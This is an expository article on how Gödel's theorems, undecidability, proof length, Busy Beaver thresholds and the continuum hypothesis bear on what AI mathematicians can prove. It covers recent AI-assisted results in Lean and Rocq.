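# Logical and complexity-theoretic limits on what superhuman AI mathematicians can resolve

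## Proofs, axioms and what it means to settle a question

Mathematical logic and computational complexity theory (the study of how much work a computation needs) both contain theorems about the limits of proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent list of axioms is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a computer can recognise the axioms, then some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from them. Later logicians found provable statements whose shortest proofs are too long to write down, and complexity theorists showed that several of their main methods cannot be used to answer the central question of their field.

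These theorems matter for AI forecasts because machines now solve famous problems. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reported in November that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the company's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. Whether such progress must eventually stop depends first on what counts as a proof.

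### A proof in five lines

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) defines a proof as a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier lines, A and "A implies B". This is a version of a definition that goes back about a hundred years, to David Hilbert. Most systems allow a few more similarly simple rules, such as replacing a term with another that equals it. A theory is a set of axioms together with its rules.

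Take the statement 1 + 1 = 2. The usual language for arithmetic has a symbol 0 and a symbol S for "the next number after", so S0 is one and SS0 is two, and the statement becomes S0 + S0 = SS0. (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, use it as a sample.) Two axioms about addition are enough, and here is the whole proof:

1. For all x, x + 0 = x. *Axiom.*
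2. For all x and y, x + Sy = S(x + y). *Axiom.*
3. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0). *From line 2, putting S0 for x and 0 for y.*
4. S0 + 0 = S0. *From line 1, putting S0 for x.*
5. S0 + S0 = SS0. *From line 3, putting S0 in place of S0 + 0, as line 4 permits.*

A clerk who had never heard of addition could check this proof, because checking it only requires comparing strings of symbols. The same method works for a proof of ten million lines. Finding the five lines is harder, because the axioms permit endless other substitutions and don't indicate which ones lead to line 5.

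Mathematicians publish proofs in prose that other experts believe they could expand into this form. Nesterov knows of nobody who has ever submitted a paper strictly in Hilbert's style.

The two axioms above belong to a set of seven, called Robinson arithmetic or Q, which governs successor, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers, adds induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a given number, then it holds of every number. Induction is actually infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can express, but recognising them is a routine mechanical task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. ZFC, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is far stronger. Its only objects are sets (0 is the empty set,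 and every later number is the set of the numbers before it), and it is more than enough for all ordinary mathematics.

### Independent of which theory?

A statement is independent of a theory if the theory contains neither a proof nor a refutation of it. For example, "0 + x = x for every x" is independent of Q. One can prove each instance from Q, for 0, 1, 2 and so on, but not the general statement. To see why, add two new objects a and b to the natural numbers, make each its own successor, and let x + a = b and x + b = a for every x, including a and b. With a suitable multiplication, all seven axioms of Q still hold, but 0 + a is b. Since proofs preserve truth, the statement cannot be proved from Q. It cannot be refuted either, because it is true of the ordinary numbers. In PA, by contrast, the statement has a short proof by induction, since 0 + 0 = 0 is an instance of an axiom, and if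 0 + x = x then 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx.

Hence a statement is independent only relative to a particular theory. Any statement is provable in some theory, if only the one that takes it as an axiom, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against the common misreading of Gödel's theorem as showing that some truths cannot be proved in any theory. The theorem does show that there are arithmetical truths ZFC cannot prove, so proving them would take principles that mathematicians do not at present regard as unproblematic. To settle a question is to prove the statement, refute it, or prove it independent of a named theory. An independence proof establishes a theorem like any other, as the argument with a and b shows.

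The toy statement is also a universal arithmetical statement (Π1 in logicians' notation), which claims that every natural number passes some test a computer can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is another. If such a claim is false, a computer trying the numbers in turn will eventually find a counterexample. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, does not have this form, and no single failed test could refute it.

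A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. An inconsistent theory is worthless because it proves every statement, including 0 = 1. But a consistent theory can still prove false statements. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) mentions a theory that should persuade nobody: ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, this axiom is false, but adding it creates no contradiction, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove its own consistency.

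### What Lean does

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, checks proofs mechanically. It treats a statement as a type, in roughly the sense in which a programmer's variable has the type "integer", and a proof as an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking the expression's type. Instead of writing these expressions out by hand, a mathematician or an AI model writes in a terser language, with commands called tactics that stand for moves like "simplify" or "argue by induction". As Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes, the software expands this text into a fully explicit expression in a much simpler core language, and a small program called the kernel tests whether that expression has the right type. Tactics can be complicated or even buggy without making proofs unreliable, because the kernel rejects a bad expression whatever produced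 it. In Lean, the five-line proof above can be written as one word, *rfl*, which is an instruction to compute both sides and compare them.

Lean has its own formal theory. Bresolin and Mamino showed that, for statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, Lean can prove exactly what ZFC can prove with the added assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Lean is therefore a little stronger than ZFC, but Gödel's theorem still applies to it.

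The kernel is also software and can have bugs. According to Lean's July 2026 release notes, a malicious program could make it accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the flaw, but Ramana Kumar, who had discovered it, built a proof that exploited both the flaw and a separate bug in nanoda. The developers have fixed both. Exploiting the flaw took deliberate effort, so it casts little doubt on honest work. However, Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the "malicious" category, as code to guard against. No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

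### Single questions and infinite families

Everything so far has concerned single statements. Computer scientists mostly study decision problems, which are infinite families of yes-or-no questions, such as whether n is prime, for every n. A problem is decidable if one algorithm answers every question in the family correctly in finite time. Some problems are undecidable. For example, Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop.

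A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Undecidability means that every method fails on some question in the family, whereas independence concerns one statement and one theory. (Confusingly, logicians sometimes call independent statements "undecidable" too.) Both ideas are relevant to proof search, the task of finding a proof rather than checking one. A program can list all the proofs in PA, shortest first, and it will eventually reach a proof of any statement that has one. If the statement is independent of PA, the program runs forever, and the wait never looks any different from the wait for a very long proof.

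Decidable problems differ enormously in how many steps they take to solve. The class P contains those that some algorithm solves in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of n, the length of the input. Testing whether two numbers share a factor is in P because the number of steps in Euclid's algorithm grows only with the number of digits. Factoring a number by trying every divisor takes exponentially many steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, no present combination of machines and algorithms can factor numbers of around 400 digits.

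NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. One example is deciding whether a logical formula in n true-or-false variables can be made true. There are 2ⁿ assignments to try, but checking any one of them is easy. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is also in NP if n counts towards the size of the input, because the proof is the certificate. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody had published a proof by early December 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still treated the question as open on November 28. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a traditional "warmup" for P versus NP.

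It is easy to read too much into statements about these classes. They are worst-case statements, which measure an algorithm's running time at length n by its time on the hardest input of that length, and many problems with very hard worst cases are easy on the inputs people care about. They are also asymptotic, so they describe growth as n becomes arbitrarily large and ignore constant factors. An algorithm that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n steps counts as fast, though no computer could finish it even for n = 1. One that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps counts as slow, though at n = 1,000,000 it needs two steps where an n² algorithm needs a trillion. For any finite set of cases, there is also a fast algorithm that looks up the answers in a table. So a theorem that some problem lies outside P would not, on its own, show that any particular conjecture is hard to prove.

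### The superhuman AI mathematician

In September 2025 Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, asked an audience at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum whether there will be a superhuman AI mathematician. Humans have proved only some of all theorems, and Arora defined a superhuman AI mathematician as a system that can prove more of them than humans have (Mols 2025, *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician*).

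Any count of the theorems a system proves has to give weight to difficulty, because otherwise a program that prints 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on would soon overtake the human race. Barkeshli and colleagues describe another way to inflate the count. Joining k statements in pairs with "and", then doing the same to the results, gives roughly k^(2^j) statements after j rounds. A superhuman AI mathematician is more usefully defined as a system that settles more and harder open questions than the best human mathematicians, however much computing it uses. The essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* sets a different standard for "vastly superhuman" systems. Within a couple of hours, such a system must produce a formal proof or disproof of anything for which a human could have found an informal argument in about ten years. This standard covers only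 questions that a person could have answered, so no incompleteness theorem could prevent a system from meeting it.

Arora expects such a system because mathematical proofs can be checked automatically. In the standard form of reinforcement learning, as Harris (2025) summarises the talk in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, a model produces many solutions to many questions, people label the correct ones, and the model learns from those. Human labelling is slow, and it fails once the labellers can no longer follow the solutions. A proof checker removes both problems, because it is as reliable on a theorem that nobody has proved before as on a textbook exercise. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was trained with this kind of feedback. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), its developers generated about 80 million formal problems, had the system try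 to prove or disprove them, and fed each success back into training. When AlphaProof still could not solve a problem, it trained on variants of that problem.

However, the signal arrives only when an attempt succeeds. If a statement is independent of Lean's theory, every attempted proof or disproof fails, just as it would if the statement were merely too hard for the current model. Arora (2026), in the abstract of *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, also acknowledges "important hurdles and open questions" about this kind of self-improvement.

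According to the abstract of Arora's *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, sceptics often believe that Gödel's theorem and NP-completeness (the property of being among the hardest problems in NP) are insurmountable barriers. Arora set out to question this in the talk, and has the stronger case. Gödel's theorem applies no matter who is looking for the proof, and human mathematicians have kept proving new theorems since it was published in 1931. The theorem rules out a system that settles every arithmetical question from one fixed list of axioms, but it leaves room for a system that is better than people at mathematics.

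### Five places where a limit can bind

For any given open question, a limit can enter at five points:

1. **Does a proof exist in the accepted axioms?** In practice the accepted axioms are those of ZFC. If a statement is independent of ZFC, no search for a ZFC proof or refutation will succeed. One can still prove the independence, or argue for a new axiom.
2. **Is any proof short enough to write?** Proof length is the number of symbols in the shortest proof of a statement in a given system, and for some provable statements it is astronomical.
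3. **Can anyone find it?** A proof of a few pages can hide among more candidates than any computer could try.
4. **Do known methods reach it?** A barrier is a theorem showing that a whole class of methods cannot settle a given question. A method outside the class may still work.
5. **Can people use the result?** A correct proof may be one that nobody understands, or may prove something other than what its readers wanted.

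The first two apply to humans and machines alike, because whether a ZFC proof exists, and how long the shortest one is, are facts about ZFC. A machine can write longer proofs than a person can, as 17.4 million lines of Lean show, but even a machine can't write out a proof with more symbols than the observable universe has atoms. The third and fourth depend on the prover, since a better one searches more cleverly and invents new methods. The fifth depends on the readers.

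People arguing about AI and mathematics often confuse these points. For example, someone might cite Gödel as a reason to think that AI will be unable to resolve a particular conjecture, when there is no evidence that the conjecture is independent of ZFC and the obstacle, if there is one, lies at the third or fourth point.

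## How a statement can be unprovable from accepted axioms

Turing's theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop leads directly to independent statements. To prove the theorem, suppose a program H could read any program p and correctly predict whether p stops when given its own text as input. Then one could write a program D that runs H on whatever program it receives and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts "stops" and stopping if H predicts "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's prediction about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

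### From halting to incompleteness

Take a sound theory T whose axioms a computer can recognise, and suppose that T proves every true claim of the form "program p never halts". Anyone could then decide whether a given p halts:

1. Run p for one step.
2. Take the next string from a list of all finite strings of symbols, and check whether it is a proof in T that p never halts.
3. Return to line 1, and continue until either p halts or a proof turns up.

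Suppose T is a sound theory whose axioms a program can list, and suppose T can prove that a program never halts whenever that is true. Then we could decide whether any program p halts by running p while searching through T's proofs for one that p never halts. If p halts, the run shows it. If p never halts, the search eventually finds a proof, which we can trust because T is sound. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So some program never halts although T cannot prove it. T cannot prove that this program halts either, because that is false and T is sound. The claim that the program never halts is therefore independent of T. It is a universal arithmetical statement: for every number n, the program is still running after n steps.

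The argument requires only that a program can list what T proves and that everything on the list is true. It therefore also applies to any AI system that runs as a fixed program and never falsely claims that a program runs forever, whether the system works from ZFC, its own axioms or no explicit axioms. For each such system, there is a program that runs forever, but the system never establishes that it does.

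Gödel had found a specific independent statement five years before Turing's theorem. His construction can be restated using a program G that searches through all proofs in T and halts if it finds a proof that G never halts. (A program can be given access to its own text, so this definition is legitimate.) If T proved that G never halts, G would find the proof and halt. T would then also prove that G halts, because any theory that includes Robinson arithmetic can verify a finite computation, and so T would be inconsistent. Hence if T is consistent, it has no proof that G never halts, and G therefore runs forever.

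T might still prove the falsehood that G halts. This cannot happen if T is sound, or if it meets a weaker condition that Gödel used, ω-consistency. An ω-consistent theory never proves that some number has a property while refuting the property for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Consistency alone does not rule out the false proof. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) explains that the natural numbers of a consistent theory may include "nonstandard" ones, beyond all the ordinary ones, so a program that never halts in reality may halt in the theory after a nonstandard number of steps. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough for a different program, R, which searches for a proof of either "R halts" or "R never halts" and does the opposite of whichever it finds proved first. If T proved either statement, it could verify R's response and thus prove the other,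 so a consistent T proves neither.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, with Rosser's improvement, is that if a theory is consistent, includes Robinson arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer can recognise, then some arithmetical statement is independent of it. ZFC counts as including Robinson arithmetic because it can define the natural numbers as sets and prove the seven axioms about them. All the conditions are necessary. The theory whose axioms are all the true statements of arithmetic has no independent arithmetical statements, but no computer can recognise its axioms. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that arithmetic with addition and no multiplication also has a complete list of axioms, but this arithmetic is too weak to describe computations.

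The second theorem concerns Con(T), the statement that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If T is consistent, includes PA, and has axioms that a computer can recognise, then T does not prove Con(T). (Con(T) must describe T's proofs in the standard way, because the theorem fails for some contrived descriptions.) The argument about G above can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if T is consistent, then G never halts". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove that G never halts, which a consistent T cannot do.

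In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide provability. Robinson arithmetic proves "p halts" exactly when p does halt, since its axioms are enough to verify any completed run and it proves nothing false. An algorithm that could decide which statements Robinson arithmetic proves would therefore solve the halting problem. Provability in pure logic, with no axioms about numbers, is also undecidable. We can join Robinson arithmetic's seven axioms with "and" into a single statement A, and logic alone proves "A implies that p halts" exactly when p halts. The result extends to every consistent theory that includes Robinson arithmetic, among them PA and ZFC. So no AI mathematician can have a general method for determining, before searching, whether a statement has a ZFC proof.

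### Goodstein sequences

Whether G halts is interesting only because of Gödel's theorem, but some independent statements look like ordinary mathematics. Reuben Goodstein published a famous example in 1944. We write a number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, and continue until no number above 2 remains. For instance, 35 = 2^(2² + 1) + 2 + 1. We then change every 2 to a 3, subtract 1, and write the result in base 3, again including the exponents. Next we change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on.

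Starting from 3, the sequence is short:

| Base | Number in this base | After raising the base by 1 | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 + 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At base 4 the number is smaller than the base, so raising the base has no further effect and the subtractions finish it off.

The sequence that starts at 4 = 2² continues with 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, 60, 83, 109 and 139. At base 5 the number is 60 = 2·5² + 2·5. The last term shrinks to a single multiple of the base at base 11, where the number is 2·11² + 11, and disappears at base 23, where the number is 2·23². Each of these reductions roughly doubles the base. The next step replaces one of the squares with smaller terms, because 2·24² − 1 = 24² + 23·24 + 23. Removing those terms takes 24 more doublings, which bring the base to 402,653,183. The remaining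 square is then replaced with smaller terms too, and removing them takes 402,653,184 doublings. The sequence finally reaches 0 after 3 × 2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits.

Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0, whatever number it starts from. His proof uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. A decreasing sequence of ordinals always stops after finitely many terms. Replacing the base with ω in every term of the sequence from 4 gives a sequence of ordinals that begins ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω²·2 + ω·2, ω²·2 + ω + 5. Raising the base leaves the ordinal unchanged and subtracting 1 lowers it, so the ordinals decrease at every step and the sequence must end.

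ZFC can express this argument easily, but PA cannot. The ordinals in Goodstein's proof go up to ε₀, the first ordinal beyond all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent by using induction up to ε₀ together with methods that PA already has, so by Gödel's second theorem PA cannot justify induction up to ε₀. Goodstein's theorem could still have had some other proof in PA, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it has none.

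The lengths of Goodstein sequences grow too fast for PA to prove that every sequence ends. If PA proves that a program halts on every input, there is a limit to how fast the program's running time can grow, and the lengths of Goodstein sequences eventually exceed every such limit. PA does prove that each particular sequence ends, because a completed calculation is a proof, but it cannot prove that all of them do, just as Robinson arithmetic cannot prove that 0 + x = x for every x.

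FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) describes a more extreme case. The Laver function can be defined in a few lines of code, and its first values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, but the next is too large for any computer to store. Assuming a very strong axiom of set theory called I3, Renrui Qi proved that PA cannot prove that the function has a value for every input. FrenzyMath repaired and refined the proof and formalised it in Lean.

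The first well-known example from ordinary combinatorics is a theorem that Paris and Leo Harrington published in 1977. It strengthens Ramsey's theorem, which says that large enough structures always contain orderly parts. Among any six people, for example, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. More generally, for any positive whole numbers k, c and m, if N is large enough, then every colouring of the k-element subsets of {1, ..., N} with c colours has a set H of at least m of these N numbers whose k-element subsets all have the same colour. PA proves this. Paris and Harrington added the requirement that H have at least as many members as its smallest element, so {3, 7, 20} could qualify but {5, 7, 20} could not. The strengthened theorem is still true, and ZFC proves it, but the required N grows so fast as k, c and m increase that PA cannot prove such an N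 always exists.

Neither theorem has been an obstacle for mathematicians, since they do not restrict themselves to PA. The same would be true of an AI system unless someone confined it to PA.

### The continuum hypothesis

Independence from ZFC is more serious, because most mathematicians would not add axioms beyond ZFC. The best-known case is the continuum hypothesis. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than natural numbers, in the sense that no list indexed by the natural numbers contains every real. The size of the set of natural numbers is called ℵ₀, and the next two larger sizes are ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that the set of real numbers has size ℵ₁, so that no set of reals is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of all reals.

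In 1938 Gödel announced that ZFC cannot refute the continuum hypothesis if its axioms are consistent. He built a restricted world of sets in stages, one for each ordinal. Each stage adds only those collections of existing sets that a formula can define, using existing sets as parameters. The sets that appear at any stage make up the constructible universe, L. Gödel proved that all the axioms of ZFC hold in L, and that every real number in L (as a set of natural numbers) appears at a stage with only countably many stages before it. There are ℵ₁ such stages, and each adds only countably many sets, because only countably many formulas and parameters are available. So L contains at most ℵ₁ real numbers, and the hypothesis holds there. Anything ZFC proves must also hold in L, so ZFC cannot refute the hypothesis. The same method, using the objects a and b, showed that "0 + x = x" is unprovable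 in Robinson arithmetic.

Paul Cohen did the opposite in 1963 with a technique called forcing, which enlarges a world of sets instead of restricting it. Suppose M is a world in which ZFC holds and which, seen from outside, has only countably many sets. M is then missing many real numbers, and Cohen planned to add ℵ₂ of them. Adding arbitrary ones could break the axioms, since a badly chosen real might encode information about M that M cannot accommodate. Cohen therefore built the new reals from finite pieces of information, such as "digit 3 of new real number 5 is 1". He extended these pieces step by step to meet every requirement that can be described in M and that any piece can be extended to satisfy. Because M is countable from outside, one can list these requirements and meet them in turn.

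One requirement is that new reals 5 and 8 differ at some digit. Any finite scrap leaves digits of both unspecified, so it can always be extended to make them differ. The same argument applies to every pair, so all the new reals are distinct. Cohen showed that every truth about the enlarged world follows from some finite scrap, and that M can define which scraps guarantee which statements. This let him check that ZFC still holds in the enlarged world. He also showed that ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are still different sizes there, so the enlarged world has at least ℵ₂ real numbers and the continuum hypothesis fails in it. Together the two constructions prove that, if ZFC is consistent, the hypothesis is independent of it.

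This settles the continuum hypothesis in the sense of the previous section, although some set theorists still hope for new axioms that would decide it. However, neither construction can show that an arithmetical statement is independent, because L and Cohen's enlarged worlds have the same natural numbers as the worlds they start from. Any claim about whether a program halts therefore has the same truth value in the original world and the new one. Finding a halting question that ZFC cannot decide requires Gödel's second theorem.

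### Busy Beaver numbers and the reach of ZFC

Logicians use Turing machines to measure how complicated a program must be before ZFC cannot prove that it runs forever. Turing machines are about the simplest computers that can run any algorithm. Each machine has a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and is always in one of n states. A table specifies, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write, which way to move along the tape, and which state to enter next or whether to halt. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long an n-state machine can run on a tape of zeros if it eventually halts. The largest possible number of steps is the Busy Beaver number BB(n).

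Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether any n-state machine halts on that tape by running it for BB(n) steps and checking whether it was still going. No algorithm can therefore compute BB(n) for every n. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the obvious approach for a particular n, which is to list all the machines, simulate each one, discard those that show signs of running forever, and see which of the rest runs longest. The hard part is proving that the discarded machines never halt. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) did this for five states, using the proof checker Coq (now called Rocq) to settle the behaviour of 181,385,789 machines. It proved that BB(5) = 47,176,870, the first new Busy Beaver number in over 40 years.

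BB(6) remains unknown. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt, which a contributor called mxdys found in June 2025, runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, where 10↑↑k is a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 six-state machines, not counting equivalent ones, were still undecided on 30 October 2026. The count had been 964 on 8 September, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of September's progress to AI solvers.

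The remaining work may involve problems like whether Antihydra, one of the six-state machines, ever halts. Antihydra in effect computes the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, and so on, in which each term is one and a half times the last, rounded down. It halts if the odd terms so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even terms occur about as randomly as heads and tails, this almost certainly never happens, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has proved that the question is independent of ZFC either, so mathematicians may only lack the right methods.

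If ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(n) when n is large enough. We can build a machine, with some number N of states, that lists all the proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving Con(ZF). If ZF could prove the true value of BB(N), it could also verify, by a finite calculation, that the machine is still running after BB(N) steps, and conclude that it never halts. So ZF cannot prove the value of BB(N), or of BB(n) for any larger n. The axiom of choice makes no difference, because a theorem of Joseph Shoenfield implies that ZFC and ZF prove the same machines to run forever.

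The remaining task is to build such a machine with as few states as possible. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit example, with 7,910 states. Instead of listing proofs, their machine tested a combinatorial statement due to Harvey Friedman, and the argument depended on the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC and on a result for which Friedman has published no proof. Stefan O'Rear soon produced much smaller machines that search for a contradiction in ZF directly. The main steps since then, as BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records them, are these:

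| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

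The last three have formal proofs in Rocq, which their developers wrote with the help of AI models. The record had stood at 432 states for more than a year, and it fell by half within ten days in October. Mira had announced machines of 387, 314 and 256 states in September. AI systems have thus helped to narrow down where ZFC's limit lies. It is somewhere from 6 to 215 states, and the lower bound holds because the proof of BB(5) uses nothing beyond ZF. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF's limit is at 20 states or fewer, and in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* he wondered whether it might be 7, 8 or 9. Neither guess has been proved, and a proof would require far smaller machines than anyone has built.

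Other theories have their own thresholds. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine that ZFC cannot prove runs forever, even with an added axiom asserting that there are arbitrarily large "subtle cardinals", a kind of very large infinite set. A stronger axiom can move the threshold but cannot remove it. On 16 November, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a contributor used an OpenAI model to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. This does not beat the record for ZF, because New Foundations is much weaker than ZF. But New Foundations is stronger than PA, so PA cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

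Lean, however, can prove that Reshetnikov's 215-state machine runs forever, because its theory is strong enough to prove ZF consistent. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, showed that the consistency proof needs only two of Lean's infinitely many universes (levels of types) and the principle that every statement is either true or false, without the axiom of choice. So an AI system that works in Lean can already answer a halting question that is independent of ZFC.

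The number of states in a machine is a poor guide to whether ZFC can settle its behaviour. In 2016 Yedidia built a 5,372-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, as Aaronson recounts in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia published one with 120 states. Two months later, Alpöge proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which implies that both machines run forever.

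## Which open questions might be independent, and what new axioms can settle

Joseph Shunia's 120-state machine can test the Riemann hypothesis because the hypothesis, though usually stated in terms of complex numbers, is equivalent to a universal arithmetical statement. Jeffrey Lagarias found a simple version in 2000. For a positive whole number n, let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + e^H × ln H. When n is 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the bound is about 28.32. If the inequality failed for some n, a computer could discover this by calculating the bound to enough decimal places.

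Aaronson's *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?* (2003) classified several famous problems by logical form in this way. A problem's form affects how it could turn out to be independent and what its independence would reveal.

### One quantifier or two

Fermat's Last Theorem is a universal arithmetical statement (Π1), like Goldbach's conjecture and Lagarias's version of the Riemann hypothesis. A Π2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that the pair x, y passes this test", with no limit on how large y may be. The twin prime conjecture is Π2, because for every n there must be a prime p above n such that p + 2 is also prime. Goodstein's theorem is Π2, because for every starting number there must be a step at which the sequence reaches 0. P ≠ NP is also Π2, because for every program and every polynomial time limit there must be a logical formula on which the program fails to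 determine, within that limit, whether the formula can be made true.

Strengthening a Π2 statement can turn it into a Π1 statement. For example, the twin prime conjecture would follow from the claim that, for every n above 100, there are at least log log log n twin primes below n, and a computer could test this claim one n at a time.

If a Π1 statement is independent of PA, it must be true. If it were false, it would have a counterexample that a finite calculation could confirm. PA can prove the result of any such calculation, so it would refute the statement, and the statement would not be independent. The same argument works for any theory that includes Robinson arithmetic, such as ZFC.

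Anyone who proved Goldbach's conjecture independent of PA would have proved the conjecture, using methods that go beyond PA. Aaronson points out that the hero of Apostolos Doxiadis's novel *Uncle Petros and Goldbach's Conjecture* misses this when he wonders whether the conjecture is independent. ZFC cannot prove outright that the conjecture is independent of ZFC, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement and ZFC cannot prove its own consistency. At best, ZFC could prove that the conjecture is independent if ZFC is consistent, and anyone who trusted ZFC would then have to accept the conjecture.

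The twin prime conjecture, by contrast, is a Π2 statement. A proof that it is independent of ZFC would leave its truth unknown, because no finite calculation could confirm that a given pair of twin primes was the last.

Some philosophers have also used logical form to judge what AI can do. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) argued that AI had so far settled only statements that some finite object exists, which a brute-force search can confirm, and that foreseeable results would be of the same kind. Two years later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is not such a statement because no finite search could confirm it.

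### Why the continuum hypothesis is a poor guide

Gödel's and Cohen's constructions, which together showed that the continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC, leave the natural numbers unchanged. They therefore cannot change the truth value of any arithmetical statement, whether it is Π1, Π2 or more complicated. So it is a mistake to cite the continuum hypothesis, as people often do, as a warning that famous arithmetical problems may also be independent.

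Number theorists can assume the continuum hypothesis in a proof, because the assumption can later be removed. Suppose someone used it to prove the twin prime conjecture. The continuum hypothesis holds in the constructible universe L, so the twin prime conjecture would hold there too, and since L has the ordinary natural numbers, the conjecture would be true. Kleinberg (1981), in *An Absoluteness Theorem*, gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, where a proof that assumed the continuum hypothesis would yield a proof that did not.

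Joseph Shoenfield extended the principle beyond arithmetic in 1961. His absoluteness theorem covers statements of the form "for every set X of natural numbers there is a set Y of natural numbers such that ...", where the rest is arithmetical. Such statements also have the same truth value in L and in every world that forcing can produce. A real number can be coded as a set of natural numbers, so the theorem covers a good deal of analysis. It does not cover the continuum hypothesis, because that concerns arbitrary sets of real numbers.

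The questions that forcing is most likely to show independent are therefore about large infinite collections, and some of them come from outside set theory. In 1974, for example, Saharon Shelah showed that ZFC cannot settle Whitehead's problem, which asks whether every infinite abelian group with a certain property has a simple structure. Forcing cannot show that an arithmetical statement is independent of ZFC, so logicians need another method, such as proving that the statement implies the consistency of ZFC.

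### Are most truths unprovable?

A 2005 result by Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, does not hold up. They announced that, for any sound theory, the probability that a true sentence is provable tends to zero as sentences get longer. If that were so, it would be odd that mathematicians so rarely run into unprovable truths.

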